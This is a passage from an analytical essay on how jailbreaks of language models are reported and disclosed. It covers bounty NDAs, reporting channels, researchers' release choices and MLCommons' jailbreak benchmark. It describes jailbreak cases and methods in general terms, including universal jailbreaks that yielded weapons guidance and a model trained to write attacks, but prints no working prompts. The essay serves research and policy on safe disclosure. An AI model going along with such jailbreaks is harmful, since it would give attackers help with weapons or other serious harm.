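The largest developers do somewhat better, but in an August 2026 essay, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organization MATS, argued that these companies' system for handling jailbreak reports is broken. Many companies offer no official way to report jailbreaks, the main existing programs require sweeping non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), and companies grade the findings themselves. Both look for jailbreaks, so they know these programs from the finder's side. The table draws on their essay and the companies' own terms.

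| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Conditions and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and messages |
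| Anthropic's cyber program | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No NDA or payment; publication allowed once timing is agreed |
| Anthropic's safety mailbox | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety issues | Asks for enough detail to replicate the problem |
| Google's in-product reporting | Users | Individual responses | No field for the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety mailbox | Anyone | Problems with its models | Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply |

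Meta, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. According to Longpre's team, Google's reward program does accept three of its four categories of prompt attack, but it sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

The bounties pay well, but participants give up control of what they find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and in July OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 and made its program permanent. Anthropic alone decides what a jailbreak is worth, using an internal grading scheme, and may publish whatever participants submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* had a clear test, which was to find a single prompt that gets answers to all five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. However, participants could not publish their findings.

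A team that wants to release a jailbreak dataset should therefore read a bounty's terms before entering, because signing them may prevent it from publishing or even describing the attacks it submits. Gleave and Barton-Cooper add that the agreements don't clearly let a participant warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. That is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the second company can't protect anyone from a jailbreak it doesn't know about.

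Some confidentiality is reasonable because a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do serious harm if it became public before the company fixed it, and the company has little reason to trust a stranger's discretion. These reasons justify an embargo on the working prompt, but they don't explain why a participant may never say that a weakness existed and took the company four months to fix.

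Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) offers far better terms for reporting ordinary software flaws. The company supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and lets them report similar flaws to others. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action over good-faith research. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of models and directs jailbreak reports to the mailbox in the table. Researchers who report a jailbreak there can't count on the same legal protection, even though finding one may have required breaking the company's usage rules.

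Researchers outside the bounties can report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons to Anthropic's mailbox, which accepts any jailbreak, or to CERT/CC, which takes reports about any company's systems. Gleave and Barton-Cooper's claim that these researchers have nowhere safe to report is therefore too strong if taken literally, but a reporting channel is of little use if nobody responds. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

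Google says it handles jailbreaks differently because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper disagree, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Google may well be right about the hardest cases, but a company facing a year of work still needs to know what to work on, and it can't learn that from users clicking a thumbs-down button.

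### Proposals for a better system

In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute suggested borrowing methods from software security and examined how far they could help, in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, the two bodies drew up principles for programs that pay for reports of bypassed safeguards and for programs that only receive them. Separating the two lets a company accept unpaid reports from anyone while vetting the people it pays.

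Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and can warn governments and other affected companies.
- Publish the standard for grading severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Keep reporting channels open all year and for many kinds of harm.
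- Share jailbreak data and fixes with one another regularly, using an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum has already brokered among its members.

They want an independent clearinghouse, modeled on CERT/CC, to follow later. It would receive each report once, grade it, notify every affected company at the same time and set the embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder a reward from a fund the companies supply, help the finder publish, and release figures on how long each company took.

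These changes would help finders much more than publishers of full datasets. Even the narrower NDAs would cover complete prompts, so a team that wanted to publish its prompts would still need to report them outside a bounty or get permission.

The finder's paperwork is the easiest part to fix, and Longpre's team has built a tool for it. FLARE-AI has six required questions, produces a machine-readable report, and can send it to developers, CERT/CC and public databases at once. It builds on proposals from 2025, including a definition of flaws that covers jailbreaks as well as conventional security holes. The team consulted staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, and several of the organizations involved have committed to connecting their systems to the tool. That is more encouraging than Google's reply, although accepting a report doesn't oblige a company to act on it. The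 team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI avoids creating one by storing no reports itself, but an organization that keeps no reports can't grade them, enforce a deadline or count how many a company has ignored. The clearinghouse would have to hold at least some working jailbreaks, so it would need security strong enough to protect them.

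### Three researchers, three choices

Before publishing JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues shared their results and attack prompts with leading AI companies. The companies could then test the prompts before they became public, but the early notice didn't help people running Vicuna on their own computers. The team's statement doesn't name the companies or give dates, so readers can't tell how much notice the companies had or whether any of them used it.

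Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, made nearly the opposite choice. An automated attacker achieved a jailbreak in four of its 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, withheld the attack prompts and two of the five harmful objectives, offering the full material to researchers on request, but did not tell the three companies about the jailbreaks before publishing. Owiredu-Ashley's reason was that the general approaches were already in the literature and the study had found no new technical weakness.

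That would be a fair reason for describing the approaches openly, but a poor one for not telling the companies. A developer may know about a general approach without knowing which wording gets past its newest model. The paper's stated reason for withholding the exact prompts is that they could help attackers, and prompts specific enough to do that would also help the developer. Notifying three companies would have taken little effort, even if Google had no suitable form.

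*ADVERSA* also comes with open-source attack software and a model trained to write attacks without refusing. In early tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so the trained model removes an obstacle. As with *JailBound*, the release may let others regenerate what the paper withholds, and the companies would have been better prepared for that if they had seen the withheld material.

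The best-known independent jailbreaker goes by Pliny the Liberator. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release in June 2026. In July, Pliny reportedly withheld a jailbreak method, citing the political climate, but doubted that publishing it would add danger.

This reasoning separates how much a release helps attackers from how officials and companies react to it, which discussions of marginal risk tend to run together. A release can add almost nothing to what attackers can do and still provoke a reaction with large consequences, as the suspension of Fable 5 had just shown. 0DIN blamed the suspension on Pliny's jailbreak, though Anthropic traces the order to the report by Amazon's researchers. Someone who thinks a method is harmless may sensibly keep it private to avoid setting off another shutdown. But fear of a political reaction is an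 unreliable guide to safety, because a researcher could withhold a harmless jailbreak when tensions are high and publish a dangerous one after they ease. Keeping a method private also doesn't fix anything unless the finder tells the developer.

Of the three, JailbreakBench's choice is the best example for a dataset team to follow, because it let developers see the actual prompts first. A stated deadline and a retest before release would make it better still.

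### Does secrecy let companies off the hook?

Critics of private reporting usually object that a company under no public pressure can leave a fault unfixed. Barton-Cooper's unanswered message to SpaceXAI is consistent with this concern. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that companies may also avoid replying because a written record of a known danger could later help people sue them for negligence. They don't show that this explains any particular silence, and outsiders couldn't tell it from a lack of staff to answer messages. But a company that is allowed to forbid disclosure of jailbreaks even after they are fixed can also keep the public from learning how slowly it fixed them.

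If reporting a jailbreak through official channels gets no result, some finders will give up on those channels and may post the jailbreak on social media to force a fix, or sell it. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might turn to the black market.

Putting pressure on developers seldom requires publishing the full attack. FAR.AI could embarrass two companies just by reporting how little it cost to jailbreak their models. Amazon's report led to the suspension of Fable 5 within a day of reaching officials, and Amazon did not have to publish a prompt first. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think outside pressure over Fable 5 is also why Anthropic now has an open channel for cyber jailbreaks but not for biological ones.

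Publishing full details also does less good for chatbots than for software. If a company won't fix its email program, publishing the flaw lets customers switch the program off or protect themselves in some other way. The likely victims of a jailbroken chatbot are mostly people who don't use it, and they can't defend themselves by reading the prompt. Businesses that build products on the model could use the prompt to add a filter, but they can get the prompt privately.

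This reply works better for well-known organizations than for strangers. When FAR.AI reports a success rate, journalists and officials tend to believe it. An unknown researcher who says "I have a jailbreak but can't show you" is easy to dismiss, and may have no proof except the working prompt. A company might also claim to have fixed a weakness when it has only blocked the exact wording in the report. In both cases, someone outside the company needs to run the attack. A clearinghouse or a government institute could do this and publish the result without the prompt.

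If a deadline passes without a fix, a dataset team can publish the model's name, the success rate, the kind of harm and the date it told the company, but withhold the working templates. If the company then denies the problem, the team can ask an independent tester to confirm it. Publishing a template makes sense only when it can't elicit anything seriously harmful, or when so many people already have it that publication would reveal nothing new except the company's silence.

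## How a release decision is made and recorded

Teams that release jailbreak data usually record their reasons in a short ethics statement and, if they submit to a major conference, in a checklist. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. One of the checklist's 16 questions is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, justify their answer in a sentence or two, and publish the answers with the paper.

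A "yes" means only that the paper describes some safeguards, however weak. Reviewers may take the answers into account, but a "no" isn't normally grounds for rejection, so a team without safeguards has little reason to hide this. According to the instructions, "not applicable" means the paper "poses no such risks".

### Four answers to the same question

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes attack prompts without starting from seed requests, and the team planned to release 7,162 of them. On the paper's checklist, the team answered yes to having safeguards for the release, saying that users must agree to a responsible-use policy and that unsafe, highly sensitive or illegal content has been filtered out. The answer refers readers to an appendix, which mentions neither safeguard and instead says the team will review applications for access. Elsewhere on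 the checklist, the team promises to release all its code and data on publication, with no mention of applications. The main filter in the method does nearly the opposite of the filtering described in the safeguards answer. It predicts how many of six small models would respond harmfully to each prompt, and the team keeps the prompts that score five or six. Readers can check whether an application form exists, but they can't check the filtering, because neither the safeguards answer nor the appendix gives a rule for removing prompts or the number removed.

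Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) also chose to release their data for *PatchBench*, including 400 harmful answers. They collected the answers from eight open-weight models to help researchers who repair models, and selected by hand those that gave the most usable help. Weapons account for 38.5% of the answers and cyberattacks for 36%. The safeguards are warnings, a non-commercial license and a statement that the data are for defensive research. Anyone can confirm that these exist, but none restricts who can download the answers. The team says it chose the license to comply with the terms of material it reused.

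Canesse's team argues that researchers need concrete failures to test repairs on. This is a good reason to publish the prompts and the name of the model that failed on each, but a weaker reason to publish the models' answers, because the team's repair test only checks whether the repaired model refuses. Publishing the answers may not add much risk either, since readers could regenerate them, as with MHJ, but the team doesn't make that argument in its response to the safeguards question.

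Two other teams chose "not applicable". Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave the reason in *RedRFT* that their software reproduces published methods for training one model to attack another, and that the original papers had found no high risk of misuse. A reader can confirm that the five methods are public, but the original researchers assessed them separately, before anyone had combined them in one package. Zheng's team advertises that package as a way to develop new methods faster, which could also help attackers. In an appendix, the team says the benefits of its work outweigh the "controlled risks of our experiments", but giving everyone the software carries different risks from running an experiment in a laboratory.

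The *RedPhys* team gave the same kind of reason and added that it released no new attack capabilities. Both teams used the marginal-risk argument when asked whether a risk exists. It would have been more accurate to answer, "Yes, but we think the added risk is small, because...", and readers could then have examined the reason.

None of the four answers mentions a form of release that the team considered and rejected, or any evidence that would have changed its decision, so a reader can't tell whether the team decided carefully or treated the questions as a last-minute formality.

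### What MLCommons released

In October 2026, MLCommons gave a much fuller account of a release decision in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. MLCommons tested eight open-weight models on 264 seed requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreak methods. An automated judge marked 11.08% of responses to the plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% of responses to the disguised ones. For requests about weapons capable of mass harm, the share rose from 3.65% to 17.85%.

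| | Published | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each named model's overall grade and its change under attack; averages across all eight models for each type of harm and attack | Each model's results for each type of harm or attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific methods, prompts, templates and code, and which attack went with which request |
| Judge | Its steps, scoring rules and error rates | The models, instructions and thresholds it uses |

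MLCommons keeps the withheld material, the models' responses and the human ratings for auditors and researchers it authorizes. This is more open than version 0.5, when it also kept the attacks secret but published the results without naming the models.

Before publishing version 1.0, MLCommons showed preliminary results and its disclosure plan to its working group and to outside experts. It gave the models' developers 14 days' notice, which is long enough to prepare a reply but probably too short to retrain a model. A developer could have blocked publication only if its license prohibited benchmarking, and no license did.

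MLCommons also took part in a joint contribution on responsible disclosure to ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned international specification for testing AI systems that respond to text with text. Work on the specification began in September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO lists it as an approved project with a first draft, covering red teaming and good practice in documentation. The published summary doesn't mention disclosure, so the contribution may not appear in the final text. If it does, conferences could use it as a model for a better question than the one NeurIPS asks now.

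### How MLCommons reached its decision

MLCommons started from the fact that nobody can recall published results, so it treated every decision to publish as irreversible. It then judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow, rather than by the harm that would typically follow. For each type of harm, it considered six things:

- how severe the harm would be
- how widely it could spread
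- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lack information or materials
- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are

MLCommons scrutinized two types of harm most closely and reached different conclusions about them. With mass-casualty weapons, the worst outcome would be catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialized knowledge is one of the main obstacles for an attacker. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models it tests.

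MLCommons expects to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, in future releases. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that these results would be valuable to organizations that respond to this abuse.

The six criteria alone don't explain the difference. A table of results by model could help an offender choose a model in either category. For child sexual exploitation, MLCommons had also heard from people who could use the table to protect someone. It reports no comparable request for the weapons results, although governments and companies that host open-weight models might well want them. So MLCommons did consider benefits, at least when someone had described them. Its record would be more useful if it rated each type of harm on each criterion, so that readers could see which consideration decided the matter.

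For version 1.0, MLCommons withheld each model's results for every type of harm. One of its member organizations had proposed that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and MLCommons adopted that condition but couldn't meet it.

One obstacle was the small number of requests. Suppose one model gave unsafe responses to two of the 24 plain requests in a category and another did so for four. That would be weak evidence that the second model is more dangerous, because two equally safe models that each failed an average of three times in 24 would differ by at least that much about half the time. Disguising the same 24 requests in several ways produces more responses, but it doesn't make the requests more representative.

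The judge was a bigger obstacle. MLCommons compared its verdicts with human ratings and found that it passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. It also gives only a yes-or-no verdict, with no measure of confidence. Any margin of error MLCommons calculated would have covered sampling variation but not the judge's mistakes, so readers would have trusted the numbers too much.

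The same judge produced the overall grades that MLCommons did publish. MLCommons argues that grading every model against the same reference model cancels some of the judge's errors, but accepts that the errors may vary between models. A developer with a poor grade could reasonably ask why MLCommons required accuracy before publishing the detailed results but not before publishing the grade.

The condition still strengthens the record. MLCommons has said what would have to change before it publishes more, so readers of version 1.1 can check whether it kept to that condition.

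### Worst-case and expected-harm rules

The main alternative is to weigh expected harm against benefit, as Souly and colleagues did for StrongREJECT. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

The two rules can disagree about a table showing how often each model helps with weapons, which MLCommons has ruled out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table has a very small chance of helping to bring about an attack that kills 10,000 people. Suppose also that publishing it would embarrass the developers of the weakest models into improving later versions, preventing an expected 0.5 deaths.

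| Chance of contributing to the attack | Expected deaths caused | Expected deaths prevented | Expected-harm rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Publish | Withhold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | Withhold | Withhold |

In the first row, following the worst-case rule means giving up a benefit five times as large as the expected harm. Someone might still prefer that rule because, as the second row shows, the expected-harm rule leads to opposite decisions for chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and nobody can measure which is correct. A team that wants to publish will also be tempted to choose the lower estimate.

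The worst-case rule still depends on probabilities, because MLCommons considers only "realistic" harms and somebody has to decide when an outcome is too unlikely to count. The rule also can't settle whether to publish the table when secrecy could do as much harm as publication. Without public criticism, a developer might leave a weak model unfixed and someone could use it in an attack, which is also the worst case if the table is published. MLCommons can reduce this danger by privately telling developers how their models failed, though that puts less pressure on them than public criticism would.

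A rule based only on the worst single incident could also be too permissive. For example, it could allow the release of a template that helps thousands of people commit small frauds. MLCommons guards against this by including scale among its criteria.

FAR.AI published more about individual models than MLCommons did. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* named the models that were cheapest to jailbreak for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Both organizations may have been right, because FAR.AI tested hosted models, which their developers can fix, while MLCommons tested open-weight ones. MLCommons lists the ability to patch a weakness as a general consideration for releases, but not among the six criteria it applied to each type of harm.

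The worst-case rule seems too strict for the weapons table and about right for the attack prompts. MLCommons already publishes an overall grade for each model, which gives an attacker a fair idea of where to start. All eight models are free to download, so a capable attacker could also compare them directly. The table would save them a little time, but a working prompt or template could save far more and might work on models that MLCommons never tested.

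### What outsiders can check

Secrecy protects the benchmark from developers who would train on it, but it makes the results hard to replicate. An outside team could download the same models, ask MLCommons for the practice prompts from which it drew its requests, and choose its own attacks from the published categories. This would test whether the general finding holds for other attacks, but not whether MLCommons made a mistake, because any difference in results could come from the attacks, the requests or the judge.

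MLCommons itself couldn't reproduce the success rates that researchers had reported for some of the attacks, even though it usually had the original papers to work from. The reasons it gives include different definitions of success and newer models. Outsiders who try to reproduce MLCommons' numbers have less information.

MLCommons measured the judge's error rates on 859 responses, from a different set of 12 models and 15 requests than the benchmark's, and found that it marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. At that rate, it should mark at least 37.9% of any set of responses unsafe, even if all of them are safe. Yet it marked only 18.65% of the benchmark's responses under attack. Its error rates must therefore be much lower on the benchmark's responses, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published results. Readers can find this mismatch in the published figures,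 but they would need the private responses and human ratings to find its cause.

It is also unclear why three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. MLCommons suggests that the models may have recognized the attacks, failed to understand them, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't decode. Only the first would be good news about safety. Researchers with the transcripts could probably work out which explanation fits best, but a buyer comparing these models without the transcripts has to guess.

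Some problems become public only if MLCommons reports them. For example, it disclosed that it had used one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to generate prompts for one of the attacks, which may have made that model look worse than it should. No outsider could have noticed this without knowing which attacks MLCommons used. MLCommons estimated the largest possible effect and found that it wouldn't change the model's grade.

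Independent auditors are supposed to check what the public can't see. So far, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* mentions only one review, in which a member organization examined the attack code. Developers can also have a stake in the results. One author works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. This is a good reason to have someone outside the membership check the scores, though it isn't evidence of bias.

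MLCommons could also publish more without helping attackers. The eight models' responses to the 264 plain requests make up 2,112 records that contain no jailbreaks. Version 1.1 will draw its requests from a private set, so developers would gain little by training on the old ones. If MLCommons released these records for the less dangerous types of harm, with the judge's verdicts, outsiders could measure the judge's errors. They still couldn't test it on disguised requests, which are harder to judge. That would require an outside auditor with access to the full transcripts.
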